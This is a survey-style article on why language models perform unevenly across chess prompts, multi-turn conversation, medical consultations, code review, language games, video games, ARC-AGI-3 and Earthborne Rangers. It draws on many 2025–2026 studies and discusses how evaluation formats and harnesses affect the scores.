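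*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports the same experiment in mathematics. Six models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B, answered 200 questions with and without the chat template, with the same worked example in the prompt each time. All six were less accurate with the template, most of them substantially. This fits the second hypothesis, that the ability is in the weights but the format the developers intended for the model brings out less of it.

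The worked example may partly explain the result. A question and its answer, followed by a second question, form a pattern that models continue very well as plain text, and a chat template breaks up that pattern. Without an example, the template might do less harm or even help. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

To be informative for chess, this test would need an open model that plays well from PGN text. It would compare the base model continuing a bare game record, the chat model continuing the same record, and the chat model using its chat template. Weaker play in the second condition than in the first would show damage from chat training, and a further drop in the third would show harm from the format. None of the open models in dynomight's survey played well enough for this test.

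### Whether reasoning models have removed the effect

The best reasoning models of 2026 play better chess through a chat interface than the older completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the chat format no longer prevents good play. But newer models with thinking turned off are still far weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on ChessBenchLLM.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) shows a similar contrast between two OpenAI models of the same 2025 generation. gpt-5, which reasons before it answers, outscored gpt-5-chat, the version for ordinary conversation, by 84 to 28 on puzzles about advanced pawns, 92 to 40 on luring an enemy piece to a bad square, and 100 to 68 on back-rank mates. The two models differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format.

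Reasoning may help for some of the same reasons as dynomight's second trick. A model that writes at length can list the moves again, draw the board and check whether a move is legal, without anyone telling it to. That would make it less dependent on how the prompt presents the game. The model would also avoid the need to recover whatever it learned from game records, because it works out the position afresh.

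The reasoning models did not need a game record in the way older models seem to have, but the form in which they saw the board still mattered to at least one of them. In LLM CHESS, o4-mini did much better with a FEN board than with the default one. Adding the moves played so far helped it much less. Kolasani and colleagues report a rise from 73.3% to 76.7% for o4-mini and from 61.7% to 75.0% for Grok 3 Mini when the moves were added, but with 30 games each, neither rise is clearly more than chance.

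Adding examples to a prompt can lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per move in the tests by Lesort and colleagues, solved 31.7% of the puzzles with a one-sentence instruction. None of the six methods raised its average, and one that added examples of puzzles it had already solved lowered it to 23.2%. Perhaps the short examples led it to reason less before answering. The other target model that wrote at length, Muse Spark 1.2, did not improve significantly either. Three of the five language models that answered almost at once did improve, two of them by only about two points.

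Failures to write the answer in the required format also vary by model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) required models to return a move in a fixed data format and counted any unreadable answer as an illegal move. Unreadable answers made up 0.07% of GPT-4o's answers, at most 0.67% of GPT-5's and 14.4% of Claude Opus's. Nearly all of the GPT models' bad moves in that test were therefore chess errors, while Claude Opus's illegal moves included many answers whose chess could not be judged.

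Perhaps no single prompt is fair to every model. When Lesort and colleagues gave Flash Lite's best prompt to the seven other models, five did worse than with the plain instruction. The best prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only choose from the list of legal moves, improved all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

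## What makes open conversation and open-ended coding harder

A chess prompt, in any format, contains everything a player needs to choose a move, but a user's request often leaves out information the model needs. Suppose someone asks a model for a letter to a landlord about a deposit. The user may want to stay on good terms with the landlord, may not think to mention that the lease ended early, and may realise only on reading the first draft that it is too long. The model has to work out the goal from hints, follow it as it changes, and guess at unstated facts. There is also no rule for deciding whether the finished letter is good.

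Real users often spread a request over several messages. In about half of the conversations studied in *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), part of what the user wanted appeared only in earlier messages. A summary of those messages doesn't fully replace them. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that a model given a compressed version of the conversation still gave a materially different answer in 30.8% of cases.

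An unstated goal, a hidden situation and a disputed measure of success usually occur together, so it is hard to tell what caused a poor result in ordinary conversation. The most useful experiments change one of these and keep the rest of the task the same.

### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from existing tests, with the instructions split across several messages. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in separate messages.

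The researchers did this for 600 instructions covering six kinds of task and ran each one ten times per format on 15 models. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. To check that the cutting had not lost information, the researchers also sent all the pieces together as a list in a single message. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
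|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, giving the pieces as a single list produced 95.1% of the score achieved with the original instruction. Spreading them over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Stronger models' scores fell about as much as weaker ones', with drops of 37.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39%.

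Each task used the same scoring method in all three formats, so the drop can't come from conversation being harder to score. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 conference version that a model could answer after every turn and keep its best score, while a single message allowed only one attempt.

In the snowball problem, a model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get three hours. The right answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's progress to 12 snowballs an hour. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to fill in missing details, propose a complete solution too early and then build on it when new information arrived. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions, and the reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than those of the other models.

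A further experiment measured how much the earlier turns lower the model's score. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user restated every piece of information in one message, and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list opened a fresh conversation. The last message contained all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points came from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier attempts.

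A chess harness avoids much of this by sending the current position with every move, which it can do because the rules define what the position is. Nobody can describe the state of a conversation as completely, but a summary can approximate it. The researchers recommend starting a new chat with such a summary when a conversation goes wrong.

Laban and colleagues also separated a model's best performance from its consistency, using the scores from ten runs of the same instruction:

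aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Between the original instruction and the several-turn version, aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. This shows that most models kept some chance of success, and suggests that they can still do the tasks but do them erratically. However, the two measures are not independent, and a drop in success rate can show up entirely as unreliability. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only five, its success rate has halved, but its aptitude is still 100 and its unreliability rises to 100.

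Making the models less random did not help much in the several-turn version. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the original instruction, but left it at around 30 over several turns, probably because small differences in early replies lead to different conversations.

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33% instead of 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. This may be because developers have put the most effort into training with checkable rewards in programming. Laban expects larger losses with real users, since the simulated users never changed their minds.

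### People consulting a model about their health

In an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient with a common medical problem. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

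When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People consulting the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so they often missed a diagnosis that they could make from the full description. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

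Transcripts show some of the reasons. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The choice of action allowed only one answer, and the fall was much smaller there. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because people gave the answers in both groups. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of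 naming a relevant condition than the people who consulted a model, and did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results in individual scenarios did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This also limits what Laban's experiment can show, because simulated users are good enough for comparing two ways of delivering the same information but give a poor estimate of how well real people would do.

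The participants in the Oxford study used models from 2024. One of the study's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The most direct evidence on 2026 models comes from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), which used scripted patients to test recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The four cases sounded harmless at first or left out important facts. In one, the patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin.

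In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. With an added instruction to ask first, none did, so the models could hold back advice but usually didn't do so with the plain prompt. They still didn't always ask the right questions. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in reply to the first message about vomiting. Each combination ran only once, so these counts are rough.

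Newer models seem better at recognising when they cannot settle a case. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on sorting reports of safety incidents in health care. With complete information, GPT-5 scored 97.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 97.8, so a test that supplied all the facts would have shown almost no difference between them. When some information was missing, they scored 88.7 and 91.9. In cases that remained uncertain, GPT-5 scored 7.8 because it almost never passed them on for further review, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.5.

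### Code that passes its tests

Software maintainers want a change to pass the automated tests, but also to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code. They seldom state all of these requirements in the request.

In 2025 METR, which measures what AI agents can do, tested whether code that passes a project's tests is also ready to merge into the project. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to merge. The solutions lacked their own tests and documentation, or had problems with formatting and code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

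In 2026 METR asked maintainers to review solutions that agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems with automatic tests. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents did not get comments and a chance to revise, as human contributors normally would, so some of the rejected solutions may have needed only another round of revision.

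Reviewers found none of the passing solutions acceptable in the first study and about half acceptable in the second. This is encouraging, but the studies used different tasks and reviewers, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Neither study covers the agents of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gap further, most likely on faults that checkable rewards can cover, such as bad formatting.

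### Games made of language

Ordinary conversation has no fixed rules and involves another person, and either could make it difficult. Language games help separate these two possible causes because they also involve another player but have explicit rules and a definite result.

In the dialogue games that Schlangen and colleagues use, a program called the Game Master explains the rules to each player, passes messages between players and checks that they follow the rules. People followed the rules in every game and scored 72 for quality of play in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95.2 in a drawing game and 100 in a game where one player describes an item for the other to identify. o3-mini's average on these games was within five points of the human average. An unlimited choice of words is therefore not enough to make a model fail, which counts against the size of the action space as a general explanation.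 However, the models had an advantage because they played with copies of themselves, and a model may understand its own clues better than a stranger would.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the game Taboo, shows that obeying the rules is easier than communicating. Two small open models described the words on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, no more than 34% of the descriptions avoided them. When the prompt listed them, Gemma 3 4B avoided them on 91.2% of cards, and gpt-oss-20b did so on 97.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without.

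The descriptions were still poor clues. Candussio and colleagues gave each one to a model and checked whether the start of the right word was among its ten most likely next tokens. Even under the most favourable conditions, this happened for only about a quarter of the cards. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b better at avoiding forbidden words but did not reliably make its clues easier to guess. Some chess models have a similar weakness, making legal moves without making progress towards a win. However, the guessing test may be too harsh on gpt-oss-20b, because it required an immediate answer from a model trained to reason first. Results from two small models are also weak evidence of what the best models can do.

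The cleanest test of what a partner adds uses mazes. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models mazes on a six-by-six grid in three versions:

- One model sees the whole map.
- One model gets two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, and can combine them.
- Two copies of the same model get one incomplete map each and must agree on every move.

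The maze, the rules and the measure of success stay the same. About a third of the models did worse with two incomplete maps than with a whole one. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a partner.

Many of the failures were misunderstandings. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. A good opening message made a large difference. On a scale where 1 means reaching the exit, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39. GPT-4.1-mini and o3 together averaged 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first and 0.77 when o3 did. o3 tended to open by explaining its coordinate system and describing everything it could see. A single opening message of this kind considerably improved the play of two weaker models.

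Performance can therefore fall sharply even when the rules stay in place. The models failed because each needed information that the other had, and they did not exchange it clearly enough. Each model's partner was a copy of itself, so understanding an unfamiliar mind was not the main difficulty. The same explanation fits several of the results above. Laban's simulated users had facts that the models guessed instead of waiting to be told, the Oxford participants left out symptoms, and the maintainers had standards that were not in the request. Missing rules make this worse, because a rulebook is one way to give everyone the same information in advance.

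Understanding the other person does matter in some tasks. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models messages from simulated patients who exaggerated their symptoms, played them down, insisted on their own diagnosis or reported accurately. Models could infer which kind of patient they were dealing with, and several of the medium-sized and large models judged the urgency of the case more accurately when the prompt included their own inference. Those models evidently did not make full use of what they had inferred without a reminder.

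Werewolf puts more weight on this ability, because players have to judge who is lying. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. The rules still decide who wins. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that the two Gemini 3 models that led Kaggle's chess ranking in early 2026 also led in Werewolf and poker. If skill at chess came at the expense of social skill, different models would probably have led. The evidence is limited because the rankings compare models only with one another, so a model could lead at Werewolf and still be easy for people to fool.

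### Whether conversation is only harder to score

Some of the apparent gap may come from the measurements. People disagree about which of two replies is better, so a model could improve at conversation without its scores showing it. This is a serious objection to tests that rely on judgement, but it does not affect the mazes or most of Laban's tasks, where the researchers could check answers against known solutions.

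In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees conducted simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures, the experts scored 37 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest specialised medical model. On subjective ratings, the best language models scored higher than the experts for expressing empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54), but lower for conducting the interview (3.72 against 4.25). Whether the models or the clinicians seem better therefore depends on the measure. The models' high rating for diagnostic rigour may partly reflect how thorough their answers look.

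A test's format can also cause failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave models medical cases both as exam questions with fixed options and as ordinary messages from patients, and attributed some of the reported errors to the exam format. Even the designers of conversation tests have trouble defining a good answer. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran revised about 54 ambiguous tasks in their test of long conversations and replaced the grading model with one closer to human ratings.

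Preference rankings such as Arena, formerly LM Arena, rank models by users' votes, so they don't need a correct answer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that only 26 points separated the first model from the tenth in Arena's general ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026. By the Elo formula, users would prefer the first to the tenth about 54% of the time.

Such a small difference could mean that the models are almost equally good, or that voters often can't tell which reply is better. Suppose model A gives the better reply in a share w of comparisons, and voters recognise the better reply with probability q. Then

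share of votes for A = q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

If w is 0.9 and q is 0.7, A gets 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of the votes. This gives it a lead of 115 Elo points, but the lead would be 382 if voters always recognised the better reply. Random mistakes by voters therefore make models look more alike than they are. If voters share a preference for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, the models can also be ranked in the wrong order, and collecting more votes will not correct this.

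Arena's rankings for different uses put the models in different orders. The front-end development ranking covers building the part of a website or app that users see, and the agent ranking covers tasks in which the model uses tools.

| Model | General | Front-end development | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1527) | 4th (1769) | 4th (16.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (27.4%) |
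| GPT-6 Astra | outside the top ten | 7th (1764) | 6th (14.6%) |

The scores are not comparable between columns, as IT之家 warns, and some models ran at different settings in different rankings. Still, users preferred Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2 in general use and Claude Fable 5.2 in front-end development, by more than the stated margins of error in each case. The order of the two models reverses between tasks, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4 between chess and chat, but here both tasks are open-ended. Gemini 4 Carbon, which users liked best in general conversation, was also one of the strongest models at chess on ChessBenchLLM that month.

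## Games that language models play badly

Through 2025 and early 2026, most language models that could write a playable game from a single prompt could not play one even passably. Julian Togelius, who studies game-playing AI at New York University, adapted an older game benchmark to language models and described their performance in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." Similarly, strong coding models such as gpt-5.5 have played chess little better than chance.

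Togelius and colleagues explain the split in a 2026 paper, summarised in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. They argue that no current kind of AI copes well with an unfamiliar game. Systems that learn by trial and error become experts at exactly what they practised, and moving objects on the screen or changing their colours can make them fail. Planning systems like those for chess and Go need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models have learned from text instead of from sequences of game states and actions, and they have no good way to build up knowledge over long play.

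Togelius and colleagues try to explain why programming is an exception. They treat it as a game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback from tests, and one on which companies have trained their models extensively. The same explanation fits chess, because a PGN file records a game as a sequence of actions in text, which few video games provide.

By the paper's demanding standard for success, a system should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Models have improved a great deal at unfamiliar games since the paper appeared, so its claims need checking against results from late 2026.

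### One hundred games written by a model

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 100 small games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each game in JavaScript, and automatic tests looked for bugs. A researcher then played the game and asked for changes, about five times per game. Each game took around 30 minutes to make.

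Each of the 106 human participants played ten games for two minutes per game, so each game's human median is based on only ten or eleven players. Seven models played every game three times. They included Claude Opus 4.5 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same family. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes. Because models are too slow to react in real time, the game paused every second while the model chose which keys to press for the next second.

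The best model averaged 8.5 across the games, on a scale where the human median is 100. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30 to 40% of the games, and 10 to 30% of it on most of the others. They beat the median person on a few easy games.

The figure of 8.5 also depends on how Ying and colleagues combined the scores. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and counted any score below 1 as 1. Suppose a model scores 20 on 65 games and gets the minimum on the other 35:

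geometric mean = 20^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 7.0

ordinary mean = 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 1 ≈ 13.4

If the minimum had been 0.1, the geometric mean would have been about 3.1. The share of games in which the models made no progress is therefore more informative than the overall score.

Three annotators rated how heavily each game draws on seven abilities, including memory, planning and working out how the game behaves. The models came close to human scores only on games that made high demands on a single ability, and their scores fell as the number of abilities rose. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining abilities. A simpler possibility is that each added demand gives a model another chance to fail, even if combining abilities poses no extra difficulty. A model that copes with each demand 60% of the time, and must cope with all of them to succeed, would succeed in 60% of games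 with one demand but only 8% of games with five (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08).

All seven models date from 2025. Later models have improved so much on other unfamiliar games that these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

### Writing the rules and playing by them

Playing a game requires applying its rules to a changing situation over and over and choosing well each time, whereas writing the game only requires stating the rules once. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) separates the two tasks. A language model turns a game's written rules and some example play into a Python program that can list the legal actions and compute the result of each. A conventional planning algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and pick a move. The paper reports tests on ten games, four of them newly invented. In nine of the ten, the method played at least as well as Gemini 2.5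 Pro choosing its own moves.

The planner accounts for much of the success, because searching through future positions is a large part of playing well. But it could search only because the program captured the rules well enough. A model can evidently understand a game's rules and still use them poorly when it has to play move by move.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026) relies even more on code. Language models write the search algorithm itself and rules of thumb for judging positions in each game. The paper still describes playing unseen games from their rules alone as an enduring challenge.

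The games that models write may also be worse than they look. In an informal research note, METR (2026) describes a model-built version of the card-based video game Slay the Spire. A researcher who returned to it found moderate problems that the first scoring had missed, mostly ones that only close examination or an experienced player would catch. Models may seem better at writing games than at playing them partly because a game that starts and responds to the keyboard looks successful even if it has flaws, whereas a loss is easy to see.

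### Images and speed

Many video games require the player to interpret moving images, and a model that misreads a screenshot will play badly however well it reasons. AI GameStore can't show how much this matters, because it has no text versions of its games. Images are not the only obstacle, though, because language models also do badly at Zork, a text adventure from 1977 in which the player types commands and reads descriptions of places and objects. In *Playing With AI* (2026), the models completed about 10% of the game on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at roughly 20%, and the models that used extended thinking also did poorly.

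Zork also waits for the player, so slow reactions can't explain that result. In other games, speed is a weakness. The models in AI GameStore took 12 to 18 times as long as people, and many spent at least 20 minutes on two minutes of play, or about ten seconds on each of the 120 decisions in a game. They could play the faster games only because the games paused while they decided.

The pauses removed most of this handicap's effect on the scores, but a model still had to choose a full second of key presses before seeing what any of them did. To check whether this mattered, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy. The models did about as badly on these as they did overall, so slowness explains the long playing times better than it explains the low scores.

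### Unfamiliar rules

A model may fail at a new game because it can't follow rules it hasn't practised, or because nobody has told it the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) test the first possibility in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four models complete rules for 35 games and asked them to work out what happens during play, without requiring them to win or choose good moves.

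The rules were written in the Game Description Language, a formal language for programs that play many different games. A position is a list of facts, such as `(location pacman 5 3)`, and the rules determine which actions are legal and which facts hold after each move. A program can therefore check every answer exactly. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct, averaged over all 35 games.

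| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List of all legal actions | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five legal moves of its own, and the result | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

Three of the four models were good at applying the rules for a single move, which suggests that language models can handle at least some unfamiliar rules. This result also fits what *Code World Models for General Game Playing* found about turning rules into programs.

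Listing every legal action was harder. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact list in only 15% of positions, and neither Flash nor GPT-OSS ever did. But a player needs only one legal move per turn, so a model can fail this test and still play legally most of the time.

Accuracy also fell as the models had to follow more moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.4% of the time over five steps, somewhat below the 80% or so expected if it were right 95.6% of the time at every step (0.956^5 ≈ 0.80). Some of its failures had little to do with the rules. In battlebrushes, a game in which players move around a grid, it got only 30% of the five-move positions right, while the weaker Flash model got all of them. Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had often identified the right facts in that game but got no credit because it wrote them with invalid brackets.

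#### What makes a set of rules difficult

To find out which games language models play badly, Świechowski and colleagues described each game by 40 structural features. Many measure the rules, and were calculated separately for the rules that produce the next position and the rules that determine legal actions. These rule features include the number of rules, the number of conditions in each, and *rule depth*, the number of layers of other rules a player must work through before applying the top one. Others describe the whole game, such as the number of players, whether it has a two-dimensional board, and whether players really move at the same time.

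For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best predictor of failure was the maximum depth of the rules for the next position, with a correlation of −0.53. For Flash, it was the total number of those rules (−0.60). Llama did best on games in which facts are added but never removed, such as noughts and crosses (0.71). The researchers suggest that Pro, the stronger model, has trouble with long chains of inference and Flash with long rulebooks. This is plausible but uncertain, because a correlation of −0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation between games, many of the features overlap, and the strongest of 40 correlations will be large partly by chance.

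#### Disguised rules

A model that appears to follow the rules of chess might instead be relying on what it already knows about chess. Świechowski and colleagues therefore replaced the names in each game but kept its logic. The word "cell" became `term12` in one version, the invented compound "openvessel" in another and a random string in a third. The table shows how often the models gave the exact position after five moves.

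| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered terms | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of the positions exactly right under every disguise, so it was largely working from the rules. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-OSS, which lost about four-fifths of its accuracy even under the disguise it handled best. Familiar names helped more over longer sequences, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points after one move and 18.1 after ten.

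Unrelated words hurt all four models' performance most, probably because the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. Prior knowledge also caused errors in undisguised games. The description of a trading game called farmers omitted two rules that common sense would supply, and the models applied them anyway.

#### Rules that nobody states

ARC-AGI-3 tests the harder case, in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. It consists of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* explains that the foundation withholds most of the test games from the public because each one is supposed to be new to the player. A semi-private set of 55 games is available mainly to large AI companies for testing their models.

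In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The best models can now learn the unstated rules of a new game, at least in games of this kind.

They also learn the games quickly. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's leading GPT-6 model, needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the general claim that language models can't handle unseen games. It is weaker evidence about the commercial video games that Togelius has in mind, because ARC-AGI-3's games are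 small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way.

Many other models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November 2026, although it scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests with static puzzles. A model that is good at inferring rules from examples can still be bad at finding them by acting.

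### Long play and lasting memory

A language model's weights do not change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to stay in its *context*, the text it can currently read, or in notes that the harness keeps for it. Long games overflow the context, so many harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a discovery, the model may have to make it again.

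ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest measurement of how much this matters, because ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
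| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra scored almost perfectly at every level of effort. Without it, more effort generally helped but never made up the difference. ARC Prize says the Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, so the lost points reflect what Astra failed to write down or had to work out again, not an inability to understand the games. GPT-6's score in *Results* is close to the Provider Adapter figure, so part of the jump between July and September may come from a change of harness.

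#### Learning over repeated plays

Getting better at a game with practice is harder than remembering what happened earlier in it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests whether models improve with practice using Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, long and playable through text. The test covers a part of the game that takes a person two to four hours to play and in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

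Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rulebook and could take notes, but they did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All scored far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

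Their main weakness was tactical. In Earthborne Rangers, damage takes the form of *fatigue*, which removes cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures match a simple formula in which each round uses up one card plus any fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 that random play gets. The models also tried few strategies. The game offers 32 basic types of deck, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice playthroughs.

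Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

The July finding no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by comparing runs with and without practice:

learning gain = best of two scored playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two with no practice

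In July, the gains were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have also outscored the median human tested by Epoch AI, and they occasionally match the best human.

Astra's first results were higher still, with a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the organisation's reports. It exploited one very powerful card that lets a player avoid much of the game's usual difficulty, and Epoch AI then banned the card from the test. The best human player had used the card too, and no earlier model had worked out how to get the most from it. Astra's use of it was therefore a real discovery about the game, but it wasn't the broad tactical skill that the test was meant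 to measure.

The harness also affected scores here. In August, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. GPT-5.5's gain equals nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide added. Outside auditors also concluded that the test's handling of notes and compaction probably understated the models' ability to learn.

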